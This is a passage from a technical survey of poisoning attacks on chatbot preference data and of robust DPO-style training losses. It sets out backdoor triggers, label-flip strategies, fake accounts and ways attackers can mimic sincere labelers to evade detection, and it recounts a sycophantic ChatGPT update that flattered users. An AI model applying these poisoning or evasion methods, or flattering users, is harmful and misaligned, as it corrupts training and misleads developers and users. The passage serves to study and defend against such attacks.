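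User votes have, however, helped make a major chatbot worse without any known attacker. In April 2025, OpenAI withdrew a sycophantic update to ChatGPT a few days after releasing it. OpenAI said in May that several changes, including a new signal from thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, had together probably weakened the main reward signal, which had limited sycophancy. It added that user feedback can favor more agreeable answers. OpenAI did not say that anyone had manipulated the ratings, and the users who liked being flattered were presumably sincere. We can't infer from this episode how few votes would have been enough, because OpenAI was describing the combined effect of ordinary feedback and other changes.

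### What each attack looks like in the labels

Some of these attacks would be easier than others to mistake for sincere disagreement. The table sorts them by the pattern an investigator might find in the labels.

| Attack | Access assumed | Pattern in the labels | Might sincere people produce it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| RankPoison (Wang and colleagues) | whole dataset, clean reward model | flips scattered across subjects, all favoring length | yes |
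| Fewest flips (Yang and colleagues) | whole dataset, details of the model | scattered flips, perhaps with no visible theme | unlikely, except by mistake |
| One favored answer (Wu and colleagues) | some or all of the dataset | flips concentrated on similar answers | yes |
| Praise or criticism (Baumgärtner and colleagues) | can add whole pairs | choices concentrated on one named target | yes, where the target is relevant |
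| Votes for a false claim (Hillel and colleagues) | prompts and votes only | votes concentrated on one claim | the votes, but hardly the prompts |
| Secret word (Rando and Tramèr; Pathmanathan and colleagues) | prompts and labels; the latter also use a clean model | choices that reverse when the word appears | very unlikely |

Scattered flips can come from a consistent taste. People who like thorough answers will disagree with the majority on many subjects, always in favor of the longer answer, and RankPoison's labels follow the same pattern. But people with this taste would pick the longer answer throughout, while RankPoison leaves most pairs where the shorter answer was preferred alone and flips only those that serve the attack best. An investigator could see this difference only by looking at the labels that the group did not flip. The labels RankPoison changed were meant to record which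 answer was less harmful, so a labeler who chose the longer one for its length would have answered a different question.

People who care about a subject can be expected to focus on it. Sincere supporters of Planned Parenthood and people paid to promote it will both tend to choose answers that speak well of it. In *Best-of-Venom*, the prompts would have been a better clue than the choices, because the researchers picked them at random and most had nothing to do with the target. A sincere supporter has little reason to want Planned Parenthood praised in a reply about cooking. But Baumgärtner and colleagues point out that an attacker might prefer to limit the mentions to certain prompts, which would remove that clue.

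The prompts in *LLM Hypnosis* also help distinguish an attack from sincere dissent. People who believe a false rumor may vote for answers that repeat it, but they are very unlikely to write hundreds of prompts designed to make the model give the rumor in some answers and the truth in others. This difference can't be seen in a log that keeps votes without prompts, like the Chatbot Arena log with voter identifiers.

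A meaningless word that reverses someone's choices is the clearest sign of an attack, since no ordinary taste depends on it. But a trigger can also be meaningful. In another version of RankPoison, the trigger was a question beginning with "How", and the poisoned model gave longer answers than a clean one to 70.15% of such questions, compared with 54.37% of other prompts. Plenty of people sincerely want more detail when they ask how to do something, so their preference depends on the prompt in the same way a backdoor does.

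Filtering out labels that the model predicts poorly may not remove the poison. When Pathmanathan and colleagues removed the 10% of pairs with the highest loss, most of the poisoned pairs remained, presumably because the model had already learned what the trigger meant. When dissenters contradict the majority on ordinary prompts, there is no trigger to help the model predict their labels, so the same filter could remove those labels and leave the backdoor in place. An attacker can also avoid suspicion by copying a sincere group's choices, though this limits what the attack can achieve.

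## Why label statistics alone cannot separate the two

If attackers copy a sincere group closely enough, an investigator who has only the labels cannot tell the two apart. This is true even in the example of 1,000 labelers, where 50 always choose B on the same ten comparisons and the file shows which labels came from the same person. If the file didn't link labels to people, the investigator couldn't even establish that there is a minority.

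### Labels without names

Suppose the developer deletes the labelers' names. The file now holds 10,000 labels, 95% for A and 5% for B. A Bradley–Terry model fits these proportions perfectly with a single margin of ln 19 ≈ 2.94 in A's favor, as if everyone had the same preference and sometimes chose against it. At least three populations would produce the same proportions:

- Everyone leans toward A to the same degree and picks B one time in twenty.
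- 95% of people always choose A, and 5% always choose B.
- 90% of people always choose A, and 10% have no preference but toss a coin because the form makes them pick.

If each label comes from a different person, it has a 5% chance of being for B in each of the three cases, so collecting more labels won't tell the cases apart. Statisticians call a quantity identifiable if unlimited data of the given kind would determine it. Here the overall share of choices for A is identifiable, but whether a minority exists is not.

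Saravanan, Salla and Kota (2026), in *What Does Disagreement Mean?*, calculate how much anonymous choices leave undetermined. If each choice of A scores +1 and each choice of B scores −1, the average in the example is 0.9. Persistent disagreement is the variance between people's individual averages. By their formula, it could be anything from 0, if everyone shares one preference, to 0.19, if the population splits 95 to 5. The share of responses that hide a lack of preference could be anything from 0 to 10%. They also prove that if two populations produce the same anonymous choices, any test to distinguish them must be wrong at least half the time for one of them.

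The example contains slightly more information than this theory allows, because the same 1,000 people judged every comparison. Even without names, the file shows exactly 50 votes for B on each of the ten comparisons. If everyone independently picked B one time in twenty, the count would typically vary by about seven from one comparison to the next, and the chance of getting exactly 50 every time would be less than one in a trillion, so a careful investigator would notice. Most datasets lack this clue because different people usually judge different pairs.

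Anonymous labels also don't show how strongly each person prefers an option. *Direct Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences* (Shirali, Nasr-Esfahany et al., 2025) shows that such labels don't determine the average of people's scores. Suppose 96% of people prefer A by 4.55 points and 4% prefer B by 200 points. The whole group would still choose A 95% of the time, although the average score favors B by about 3.6 points.

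*Linear Social Choice with Few Queries* (Ge, Halpern and colleagues, 2026) finds that one comparison per person is enough to learn the average preference, but not how widely preferences vary. The two papers probably disagree about the average because Ge and colleagues represent each person's tastes as a vector of the same magnitude, so nobody can have a preference fifty times as strong as everyone else's. They also assume that the developer can ask about any trade-off between features of the answers. Both papers agree that one anonymous choice per person can't reveal the spread of preferences. A developer needs to know that spread to find a minority.

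### Why a third option helps

Asking people to choose among three answers can reveal a split that two-way choices hide, even if each person answers only once and anonymously. *Direct Preference Optimization with Unobserved Preference Heterogeneity* (Chidambaram, Seetharaman and Syrgkanis, 2025) studies a model in which an answer's score is a weighted sum of its features, such as relevance and style, and each person has their own weights. Suppose half the population has weights β and the other half has the opposite weights, −β. If one half chooses the first of two answers with probability p, the other half chooses it with probability 1 − p, so the average is always 50%, the same as in a population with no preferences.

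The running example shows what a third option adds. Let C be an answer whose score is always halfway between A's and B's. If everyone shares the margin of 2.94, the three scores are 1.47 for A, 0 for C and −1.47 for B. In the standard extension of Bradley–Terry to several options, an answer's share is proportional to e raised to its score, which gives these results:

| Population | A | C | B |
|---|---|---|---|
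| Everyone shares one preference | 78% | 18% | 4% |
| 95% strongly prefer A, 5% strongly prefer B | 95% | almost 0% | 5% |

Both populations choose A 95% of the time when A and B are the only options. When C is also available, 18% of the first population choose it as a compromise, but almost nobody in the second does.

Chidambaram and colleagues use an earlier result from economics to show that, given enough people, choices among three or more options identify the whole distribution of weights. The result requires that answers vary enough in every feature, that very extreme weights be rare enough, and that people's weights be independent of which prompts and answers they see. The independence condition is reasonable when a developer assigns prompts at random, but it fails on a site where visitors write their own. The proof covers only scores that are weighted sums of known features, and the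 paper leaves the case of more general reward models open.

They tested the idea on simulated users with three personalities, two of them exact opposites. Each user made one choice among phrases from a personality dataset, and they trained a separate model for each group their method found. With two options per choice, the best-matching models predicted the opposed personalities' preferences with 51.5% and 55.0% accuracy, where guessing would give 50%. With three options, accuracy rose to 58.4% for both, though it fell from 65.1% to 63.4% for the third personality. Models trained on the true groups with plenty of data reached 71% to 77%. The third option helped, but the method was still far from fully recovering the groups.

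*Learning Correlated Reward Models* (Cherapanamjeri, Daskalakis and colleagues, 2025) reaches a similar conclusion with a different model. In this model, scores follow a bell-shaped distribution, and a person who likes one answer may be more likely to like another. The paper proves that infinitely many patterns of correlation fit any set of two-way choice rates, while best-of-three choices determine the pattern. In the simplest case, where all answers have the same average score, every two-way comparison splits 50/50 whatever the correlations.

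Some developers already have data of this kind, such as Community Alignment's best-of-four choices. Splitting each choice into separate preference pairs and shuffling them may lose the extra information. Asking how strongly people prefer an answer can also help. Ge and colleagues find that one question per person is enough to identify the whole distribution of preferences if people respond only when their preference is strong. None of these methods shows why anyone preferred B.

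### Labels grouped by labeler

The group of 50 is obvious once the names are restored. If all 1,000 labelers shared one preference and independently picked B one time in twenty, the chance that a given labeler would pick B ten times in a row would be 0.05¹⁰, or about one in ten trillion. The table compares the labeler counts expected in that case with those in the actual file.

| Times a labeler chose B | Expected with one shared preference | Actual file |
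|---|---|---|
| 0 | 599 | 950 |
| 1 | 315 | 0 |
| 2 | 75 | 0 |
| 3 | 10 | 0 |
| 4 | 1 | 0 |
| 5 to 9 | fewer than 0.1 | 0 |
| 10 | about 0.0000000001 | 50 |

The investigator needs far fewer than ten labels per person here. With only two each, about 2.5 people would be expected to choose B both times if everyone had the same preference, but 50 do in the file. This fits Ge and colleagues' finding that two comparisons per person, unlike one, are enough to identify the whole distribution of preferences in their model.

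Identifying the members of a group takes more data than detecting that the group exists. In the example, all ten comparisons offer the same choice between A and B, but real labelers judge different prompts, and the investigator has to work out which ones raise the same issue. Chidambaram and colleagues note that the number of varied comparisons needed to estimate one person's weights grows with the number of features in the reward model, which may be very large. A developer could therefore know that about 5% of labelers want something different without knowing which labels to set aside.

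Asking the same person the same question twice helps separate stable disagreement from carelessness. Saravanan and colleagues show that persistent disagreement is twice the difference between how often two people disagree and how often one person contradicts their own earlier answer. In the example, two randomly chosen labelers disagree 9.5% of the time and nobody changes their answer, so persistent disagreement is 0.19, the highest value consistent with the anonymous labels. If everyone instead shared one preference and picked B at random one time in twenty, both rates would be 9.5% and persistent disagreement would be zero.

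Saravanan and colleagues warn that a stable difference between annotators may come from their values, but may also come from different grading rules or different readings of the task. If 50 annotators received an old version of the guidelines, they would stand out just as clearly as dissenters or attackers. The names in the file also belong to accounts, some of which may be fake.

### Why the motive stays hidden

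The argument that labels can't reveal the group's motive is short. It has three premises:

1. The investigator sees only the label data D, meaning the prompts, the answers, the choices, and which labels came from the same account.
2. Some possible group of sincere dissenters would produce data with the probability distribution P.
3. The attackers produce data with the distribution Q, and Q = P.

Any test for attackers is a rule that looks at D and raises an alarm with some probability φ(D) between 0 and 1. The false-alarm rate is how often the rule accuses the sincere group. The power is how often it catches the attackers. Writing E for the average over possible datasets,

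false-alarm rate = E_P[φ(D)] and power = E_Q[φ(D)]

Since Q = P, the two averages are equal, so the test flags the attackers and the sincere dissenters equally often. A test with a 5% false-alarm rate catches 5% of such attackers. To catch 90% of them, the developer would have to flag the dissenters 90% of the time.

This applies to every possible test, including a classifier trained on thousands of past attacks. More labels don't help as long as the two distributions stay equal. If the investigator thought beforehand that a group producing such data was twice as likely to be attackers as dissenters, reading the labels should not change that estimate.

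Real attackers won't copy a group perfectly, so it matters how quickly the result weakens. Let d be the total variation distance between P and Q, which is the largest difference between the probabilities they give to any event. Then

power ≤ false-alarm rate + d

With d = 0.1 and a false-alarm rate of 5%, no test can catch more than 15% of the attackers. However, d describes the whole dataset, and small differences on each label add up. Suppose real dissenters slip and choose A 10% of the time, while attackers imitating them choose it only 5% of the time. Across 500 labels, the dissenters would choose A about 50 times and the attackers about 25. Chance would typically shift either count by only about five to seven, so an investigator could usually tell the two groups apart.

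But the investigator has to know how often sincere dissenters slip. If an unusually careful group might slip only 5% of the time, attackers who slip at that rate have matched that group instead. The proof requires the attackers to match only one possible sincere group of their choice.

A developer may still be able to detect some attacks from the labels, because Premise 2 requires only that the sincere group be possible, and some possible groups are extremely unlikely. For example, a test that catches a backdoor would also flag people who sincerely prefer dangerous answers whenever a prompt contains a meaningless word, but few developers would worry about wrongly flagging such people. The argument matters most when the attackers imitate a group that the developer has good reason to expect among its users.

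### Returning several answers

*Learning from Untrusted Data* (Charikar, Steinhardt and Valiant, 2016) addresses a version of this problem by giving up on a single answer. In its setting, a fraction α of the data comes from the distribution the learner wants to study, and the rest could be anything, including data chosen by an adversary. If α is one half, the other half could be an exact copy of the real data shifted to a different place. The learner would see two identical clusters and could not tell which was real.

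In list-decodable learning, an idea Charikar and colleagues take from earlier work by Balcan and colleagues, the learner therefore returns a short list of candidate answers, with a guarantee that at least one is accurate to within a stated error. In the running example, with labels grouped by labeler, the list could contain one model that prefers A and one that prefers B. If the list must include the answer of any group that makes up 5% of the data, it might need about 20 entries, because the data could contain 20 groups of that size. Charikar and colleagues ask for a list of roughly 1/α entries or, failing that, one whose length grows no faster than a power of 1/α.

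The method works because an adversary's data can shift the answer only a little if it resembles the good data, and the learner can separate it out as its own cluster if it differs.

This kind of learning is less likely than ordinary filtering to exclude dissenters, because it doesn't discard a group's answer for being unpopular. Charikar and colleagues point out that one can treat any single component of a mixed population as the real data and everything else as fake. A developer could treat the 50 as the real data, and the guarantee would then keep their preference for B on the list whether they are dissenters or attackers.

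Small groups also get less precise answers. When α is at most one half, Charikar and colleagues' bound on the error in estimating an average grows roughly as 1/√α, so it is about three times as large for a group of 5% as for a group of 50%. Their guarantee for separating clusters also requires smaller groups to lie further from the others, so a small minority whose tastes differ only slightly may not get an entry of its own. The guarantees are for convex problems, which have no misleading local optima, so they don't carry over directly to training a language model, which isn't convex.

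Someone still has to choose a model from the list. Charikar and colleagues show that a small set of verified data is enough to make this choice, but for preferences the developer first has to decide whose answers count as verified. If the 50 are sincere, each model on the list is accurate for a different group. A developer could offer both as settings without deciding which group to trust. This would serve dissenters, but it would also give attackers the model they wanted. That is acceptable if B is a writing style, but much less so if B is insecure code.

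### What an honest majority adds

Assuming that most labelers are reliable removes the need for a list. *Efficient PAC Learning from the Crowd* (Awasthi, Blum and colleagues, 2017) studies labelers who answer questions that have a correct answer. At least half are good, meaning each is wrong on at most a small fraction ε of questions. The others are bad, and each is wrong on at least 4ε. Awasthi and colleagues prove that an algorithm can then find, with high probability, all of the good labelers and none of the bad ones. The number of questions per labeler grows only with the logarithm of the number of labelers.

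Two good labelers can disagree on at most 2ε of questions, because each is wrong on at most ε. A good labeler and a bad one must disagree on at least 3ε. The good labelers therefore form a tight cluster that contains no bad labelers, and since they make up at least half of the total, the algorithm can identify which cluster to trust.

In the running example, this reasoning would classify the 950 as good and the 50 as bad, whether or not the 50 were lying. It assumes that most labelers answer honestly, and that there is a single correct answer, which honest labelers will nearly always give. The second assumption is usually safe for a question like whether a photo shows a cat, but it begs the question for preferences, because a dissenter is an honest labeler who gives a different answer.

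If the developer keeps only the first assumption, that most labelers are honest, it cannot tell whether the 50 are lying. The assumption holds for a file with 950 honest labelers and 50 liars, and also for a file with 1,000 honest labelers.

The developer could conclude more with a tighter limit on the number of attackers. Suppose it had evidence that at most 20 of the 1,000 labelers could be attackers. Then at least 30 of the 50 are not attackers, and if the developer can also rule out shared mistakes, they must be sincere. It still wouldn't know which 30, but it would know that discarding the whole group would exclude sincere labelers. The evidence for the limit has to come from outside the labels, perhaps from how the developer recruited people.

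Even when most labelers are honest, attackers can be the majority on some prompts. If they use a secret word, they may be the only people labeling the prompts that contain it.

### Patterns that sincere groups rarely produce

Attackers usually want something that no sincere group wants, which can make them detectable. The most obvious sign is choices that reverse when a secret word appears, but others are subtler.

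A sincere preference should carry over from one choice to another. Someone who prefers a response because it is shorter should still prefer it when it is reworded at the same length. An attacker working from a list of target pairs, as in RankPoison, may not be consistent on other pairs. But sincere people are sometimes inconsistent too, so a few contradictions are only weak evidence of poisoning.

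Too much agreement can also be suspicious. If 50 sincere dissenters each chose B 90% of the time, the chance that all of them would choose it on all ten comparisons would be 0.9⁵⁰⁰, or about 1 in 10²³. This is no evidence against the 50 in the running example, because the majority there is just as unanimous. If most labelers in a real file slipped occasionally and one group never did, an investigator would have reason to look further, though the group might still be innocent, for instance if its members were better trained.

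Attackers can hide each of these signs, but doing so usually weakens the attack. To look like people who choose B 90% of the time, the 50 attackers would have to choose A in 50 of their 500 labels. To look consistent, they would have to follow the taste they are imitating even on pairs where doing so doesn't help the attack or works against it. The better the imitation, the more their labels push the model toward what the sincere group wants, which may not be what the attackers want.

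### What a perfect imitator can gain

Suppose the attackers' labels have exactly the same distribution as those of a sincere group of the same size judging the same items. Training uses only the data, so it produces the same models with the same probabilities in both cases. Perfect imitation therefore limits the damage, because the attackers gain only what the sincere group would have gained. This conclusion comes from reasoning, not from experiments with real attackers, and it depends on the two groups being the same size and judging the same items.

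Attackers can exceed the bound by inflating their numbers. Suppose 950 labelers prefer A, and 10 people who want B use 50 accounts. Each comparison then gets 50 votes for B instead of 10. If the model can set the margin for that comparison freely, A's lead falls from ln 95, about 4.55, to ln 19, about 2.94, and the predicted preference for B rises from about 1% to 5%. Real people can have the same effect by joining a sincere group under false pretenses. If 50 attackers copy 50 sincere dissenters already in the data, B gets 100 votes out of 1,050, or 9.5%. Their labels don't distinguish the attackers from the dissenters, and together they have the influence of a group twice the size of the sincere one.

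Attackers can also gain by choosing which items to label. Suppose an obscure comparison has only 10 honest labels, all for A. If all 50 attackers find it and vote for B, they supply 83% of the labels and reverse the result. If the developer had assigned items at random, few of the 50 would have seen it. Sincere people may also seek out subjects they care about. Attackers who copy a sincere group's choice of subjects therefore again gain no more than that group would, but on an obscure subject that could be nearly complete control over the result.

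A developer can narrow both gaps without knowing who the attackers are. Assigning prompts at random stops attackers from choosing which items they label, and limiting each person to one account, as far as the developer can enforce it, stops them from casting extra votes. But random assignment also disadvantages sincere minorities, because people with special knowledge of a subject would see fewer of the prompts where that knowledge matters.

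Even when the bound holds, it may still allow serious harm, because an attacker can choose which group to imitate. Some people sincerely want chatbots to give dangerous instructions, and an attacker who imitates 50 of them does as much damage as those 50 would. The bound is therefore as high as the harm that the worst plausible sincere group of that size could do.

The trained model is the same in both cases, but the result is less fair if the 50 are attackers. If they are sincere and typical of the users, about 5% of users prefer B, and the developer has reason to give their preference some weight. If they are attackers, the model has shifted toward B on behalf of users who don't exist, and everyone who prefers A gets a slightly worse model.

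## What noise-robust training losses do to a minority

A developer who can't tell why 50 people chose B might settle for a training objective that limits the influence of any small group, whatever its motives. Researchers have designed several such objectives, called robust losses, usually to handle careless labeling mistakes. Most of them change how much each label affects the model in DPO. Because these losses use only the labels, they reduce the influence of attackers and dissenters equally if the two groups make the same choices.

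DPO, the baseline, weights each label by 1 − p, where p = σ(m) is the probability that the model gives to the label as submitted. In the running example, the two groups balance at a margin of ln 19, about 2.94. The model still favors A at that margin, but the dissenters stop it from moving any further toward A. Some robust losses remove that limit.

### Losses that assume random flips

Conservative DPO, which Eric Mitchell proposed in 2023, assumes that a fraction c of the labels are random flips. It hedges each label by mixing in some of the loss for the opposite label:

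(1 − c) · (−log p) + c · (−log(1 − p))

The gradient of this loss gives each label the weight 1 − p − c. A label that strongly contradicts the model keeps a weight of almost 1 − c. A label whose predicted probability is already above 1 − c gets a negative weight, so training on it lowers that probability. With c = 0.05, training in the running example settles at a predicted preference for B of 9.5%, compared with 5% under DPO. The loss slightly favors the dissenters here because it discourages confident predictions, and the model was confident in the majority's preference.

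Chowdhury and colleagues object that conservative DPO is biased, since averaging it over the random flips does not give back the loss on the true labels. Their rDPO subtracts the second term and rescales:

[(1 − c) · (−log p) − c · (−log(1 − p))] / (1 − 2c)

If each true label flips independently with probability c, the average of this expression equals the DPO loss on the true label. The weight becomes 1 − p + c/(1 − 2c), so a contradicting label gets slightly more weight than it does in DPO.

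Every label for A also gains the same constant, and there are nineteen times as many of them, so dissenters lose overall. Training settles where the predicted preference for A is (0.95 − c)/(1 − 2c). With c = 0.02, that leaves 3.1% for B. With c = 0.05, it leaves nothing, and the margin grows without limit. Setting c = 0.05 assumes that 5% of labels are flips, and the 500 labels for B account for all of them.

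The choice of c, the assumed flip rate, therefore matters a great deal. Chowdhury and colleagues' theory assumes that the developer knows this rate, and they suggest tuning it in practice by cross-validation on held-out labels. But those labels come from the same labelers, so they can't show whether the 5% for B are mistakes or tastes. They also prove that random flips increase the bound on the estimation error by a factor of about 1/(1 − 2c), which is 1.1 at a flip rate of 5% and 5 at a rate of 40%. This guarantee is useful if the flips are mistakes, but it bounds the distance to a single true preference, so it doesn't account for a second group with a different preference.

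### Influence functions and the redescending property

Both of these losses leave a strongly contradicting label with roughly its full weight. Fujisawa and colleagues argue that a robust loss should do more and make the weight fall to zero. They state the goal using influence functions, a standard tool in robust statistics. Let θ(ε) be the parameters that training reaches when a fraction ε of the labels is corrupted. The influence function measures how fast the parameters start to move as corruption is added:

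IF = | dθ(ε)/dε | at ε = 0

Corrupting a small fraction ε of the labels then shifts the parameters by about ε times this number. The calculation starts at the clean optimum, where the average gradient is zero. The corrupted labels add their own gradient, and the parameters move until the gradient of the clean labels cancels it. The distance they move depends on the corrupted labels' gradient and on the curvature of the clean loss. The curvature stays the same however extreme the corrupted labels are, so their gradient determines how the shift changes as they become more extreme.

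A loss is redescending if a label's influence falls to zero as the label contradicts the fitted model more strongly. If someone records 100 people's heights and enters one as 170 meters, the mean shifts a lot, and it would shift further if the entry were larger. The median barely shifts, but the entry still counts as one tall person. A redescending estimator ignores the entry. DPO behaves like the median, because the weight it gives a label never exceeds 1 but stays close to 1 for the most extreme labels.

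The example also shows the assumption behind this property, which is that very improbable entries are errors. Nobody is 170 meters tall, so ignoring that entry does no harm. But a person can sincerely hold a preference that the rest of the data makes very improbable.

Dr. DPO, a distributionally robust variant from 2024, doesn't need an assumed flip rate. Its loss is

−β′ · log( average of p^(1/β′) )

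where the setting β′ controls how strongly training favors labels that the model already finds likely. The weight of a label is proportional to p^(1/β′) · (1 − p). With β′ = 1, a label for A and a label for B have equal weight at every margin, so the majority always outweighs the minority 19 to 1 and the margin grows without limit. With β′ = 2, training settles at a margin of about 5.9 and a predicted preference for B of about 0.3%. Very large values of β′ bring back ordinary DPO.

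Fujisawa and colleagues list Dr. DPO among the losses that are not redescending, but their proof appears to contain a mistake. It divides each flipped label's weight by an average taken over flipped labels only, which shrinks along with the weight. The loss's gradient instead uses an average over the whole dataset, which stays well above zero because the model assigns most labels a high probability. With that average, the weight of a label that contradicts the model falls to zero. A developer who chose Dr. DPO based on the paper's classification, hoping to preserve some influence for dissenters, could therefore lose that influence.

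### Hölder-DPO in the running example

Fujisawa and colleagues' own method, Hölder-DPO, assumes that fewer than half of the labels are flipped and that the flipped ones are very improbable under the clean model. Training minimizes

−(1 + γ) · average of p^γ + γ · average of p^(1+γ)

where γ controls how strongly the loss discounts improbable labels. As the margin m rises, p rises at the rate p(1 − p). The derivative of one label's contribution is therefore

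−γ(1 + γ) · p^γ · (1 − p) + γ(1 + γ) · p^(1+γ) · (1 − p) = −γ(1 + γ) · p^γ · (1 − p)²

The weight is proportional to p^γ · (1 − p)², or σ(m)^γ · (1 − σ(m))² in terms of the margin m. The factor p^γ makes the influence of a contradicting label disappear.

Fujisawa and colleagues don't apply this weight to a consistent minority, so the calculation that follows is not theirs, but it is easy to check. DPO balances at m = ln 19 because 0.95 × 0.05 = 0.05 × 0.95. At the same margin with γ = 2, the value that the paper uses by default, the two sides push with these strengths, leaving out the common factor:

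majority: 0.95 × (0.95² × 0.05²) ≈ 0.00214

minority: 0.05 × (0.05² × 0.95²) ≈ 0.00011

The majority outweighs the minority 19 to 1 at every margin, because p² · (1 − p)² doesn't change when p and 1 − p are swapped. So the dissenters never stop the model from moving toward A. Each label's weight does shrink as the margin grows, and at m = ln 19 it is about 1/28 of what it was at the start, so a training run of ordinary length will end at a finite margin. That margin depends on the length of the run, and the dissenters can only slow the model slightly.

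When γ is below 2, however, the two sides balance at a margin of (ln 19)/(2 − γ). This equals the margin at which DPO balances when γ = 1 and is twice as large when γ = 1.5.

An approximation in the practical version of Hölder-DPO removes the balance, not its redescending property. In theory, the second term of the loss sums p^(1+γ) over both possible labels for a comparison. The practical version averages it only over the labels that actually occur, which Fujisawa and colleagues call coarse and list as a limitation. If the second term counted both possible labels, training would settle at ln 19 again, but it would also stop erasing random slips on these comparisons, because 50 slips and 50 dissenters produce the same number of labels for B.

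The table shows the weights under each loss at m = ln 19, with c = 0.05, β′ = 1 and γ = 2. Weights are comparable only within a row.

| Loss | Each A label | Each B label | Total for A : total for B | Predicted preference for B after long training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | 0.05 | 0.95 | 1 : 1 | 5% |
| Conservative DPO | 0 | 0.90 | only B pushes | 9.5% |
| rDPO | 0.11 | 1.01 | 2 : 1 | approaches 0% |
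| Dr. DPO | 0.05 | 0.05 | 19 : 1 | approaches 0% |
| Hölder-DPO | 0.014 | 0.014 | 19 : 1 | approaches 0% |

A chatbot trained with ordinary DPO would hardly ever give answer B in this example too, even though the predicted preference for B is 5%. This is because the margin includes the factor β, which Fujisawa and colleagues set to 0.1. With that value, a margin of ln 19 means that training has multiplied the ratio of A's probability to B's by about six trillion.

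The choice of loss affects the answers more when the vote is close. Suppose 60% of labelers prefer A and the model was equally likely to give either answer before training. DPO then settles where A is about 58 times as likely as B, so the model still occasionally answers B. Hölder-DPO with γ = 2 doesn't limit this ratio, and the labels of a 40% minority stop offsetting the majority's, just as those of a 5% minority do.

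### Tests on random flips

Fujisawa and colleagues tested Hölder-DPO by flipping labels at random, so they knew which ones were wrong. In one experiment, GPT-2 large, an old and small language model, wrote pairs of continuations for the openings of film reviews, and a sentiment classifier picked the more positive one in each pair. The researchers trained on 10,000 of these pairs with 10% to 40% of the labels flipped. At every flip rate, Hölder-DPO produced more positive text on average than DPO, conservative DPO, rDPO and Dr. DPO.

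The method also identifies suspicious labels without needing a verified set of clean ones. After training, it estimates the contamination rate from the probabilities that the model gives to the labels, then flags that share of the pairs, starting with those whose labels have the lowest probability.

With 40% of labels flipped and γ = 2, Hölder-DPO estimated the contamination at 24%, and 93% of the pairs it flagged were flipped. By those figures, it found about 55% of the flips and wrongly flagged about 3% of the correct labels. With γ = 6, it estimated 41%, and 83% of the flagged pairs were flipped, so it found about 86% of the flips but wrongly flagged about 11% of the correct labels. Average reward was lowest at γ = 1, the only tested value that keeps DPO's balance in the calculation above. This suggests that some of the robustness comes from fully favoring the majority.

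The results also held for dialogue. Detection of the flipped labels was nearly perfect on a cleaned version of HH-RLHF with 42,500 training pairs, in which GPT-4's answers had replaced poor ones. The researchers also trained two larger models, with 8 and 12 billion parameters, on multilingual conversations with 40% of labels flipped. A GPT-4 judge preferred the Hölder-DPO models' answers to the dataset's preferred answers 63% and 65% of the time, compared with 58% and 60% for DPO. rDPO did slightly worse than DPO on both models.

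Random flips fall on pairs regardless of content, so a model can learn the pattern from the other pairs and treat the flips as exceptions. A consistent minority's labels, however, form their own pattern, and what happens to them in training depends on which pairs they fall on.

In the running example, the majority outvotes the 50 dissenters on all ten comparisons. The loss does not use annotators' names, so the dissenters' labels have nearly the same effect as random flips at a rate of 5%, and the test results apply to them too. If the trained model is fully confident in A, the method's formula gives a contamination rate of exactly 5%, and the method flags all 500 labels for B, just as it would if they were slips.

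The opposite happens where the minority supplies most of the labels. On the obscure comparison judged by 10 honest labelers and 50 attackers, DPO settles at a predicted preference for B of 83%. Hölder-DPO with γ = 2 moves toward 100% because the attackers are the majority there, and it would flag the honest labels as mistakes. The same happens with attackers who use a secret word. So a redescending loss works best against attackers whom honest labelers already outvote, and it can make things worse where attackers outnumber them.

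### What Hölder-DPO flagged in real data

Fujisawa and colleagues then ran the method on Anthropic's HH data without adding any flips. It estimated that about 25% of the labels were contaminated, which they consider consistent with earlier reports of noise in the dataset.

Like the figure in those reports, the estimate doesn't separate noise from disagreement. Suppose honest labelers split 70 to 30 on every comparison, and training makes the model fully confident in the more popular answer. The formula would give a contamination rate of 30% even though nobody mislabeled anything.

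The flagged pairs often involved requests that a chatbot should refuse. Fujisawa and colleagues print two examples, in which one user asks how to snort cocaine and another asks where to hide a camera or tracker among someone's belongings. In both examples, neither answer refuses, and the labeler preferred the less informative one. The researchers count these labels as flips because the more informative answer should have won on helpfulness.

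But someone who thinks a chatbot should give less help with hidden cameras would choose exactly as these labelers did. That preference is sensible, and the labels may be accurate. The model assigned them low probability, presumably because informative answers win in most of the dataset. Whether a request like this belongs in the training data is a separate question about harm, and a label's low probability doesn't answer it.

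Removing the flagged pairs improved the results of every training method tested. DPO and Dr. DPO trained on the filtered data even beat Hölder-DPO trained on the original data. The measure was again how often a judge model, listed in the appendix as GPT-4.1 nano, preferred the new answers. Because the score reflects only that judge's preferences, it could rise while the model became worse for people with different preferences.

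In an appendix on broader impact, Fujisawa and colleagues write that their idea of robustness assumes the majority opinion in the training data is the true target and treats minority opinions as "noise to be filtered out". They think this is often reasonable for removing toxicity or following instructions, where people tend to share a standard. But they call it inappropriate and potentially harmful to disregard minority voices when the task involves forming opinions or deliberating, and they recommend methods that account for underrepresented groups.

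This statement of the limits is fair but hard to act on. A general preference dataset mixes questions about coding, politics and religion, and the loss applies one rule to all of them. A developer would have to sort the prompts first and use the redescending loss only where a shared standard exists. The hidden-camera example shows that even sorting would be difficult, since helpfulness and harmlessness are both widely shared standards, yet the label was right by one and wrong by the other.

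The appendix also calls the majority assumption utilitarian, which seems wrong because Hölder-DPO counts labels and ignores how strongly people prefer each answer. Under utilitarianism, a small group with a lot at stake could outweigh a large one that barely minds.

### Trimming without regard to the label

Another defense avoids judging labels by their popularity. Yang, Xu and Lai, who had earlier worked out which labels an attacker should flip, present it in *Robust Direct Preference Optimization under Preference Label-Flip Attacks* (2026). The defense uses the same fact about log-linear models as their earlier work, that flipping a label shifts the gradient by a fixed amount, which is larger the more the two answers' features differ. The length of this shift is the pair's impact score. This score is the same whichever answer the labeler preferred, so the developer can calculate it before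 training without trusting any label.

Their method, Trim-K, removes the K pairs with the highest scores and runs DPO on the rest. K must be at least the number of flips the attacker could have made. A softer version keeps all the pairs but gives the top K less weight. With the settings in their main experiment, the highest-impact pair keeps about 9% of its weight.

Trim-K limits the damage from attacked pairs without identifying them, by ensuring that any remaining flips are on pairs where a flip has less effect. Yang and colleagues prove a bound on how far the resulting gradient can be from DPO's gradient on clean data. One part of the bound covers the remaining flips, and the other covers the bias from discarding pairs, which is at most 4βK/N for a dataset of N pairs.

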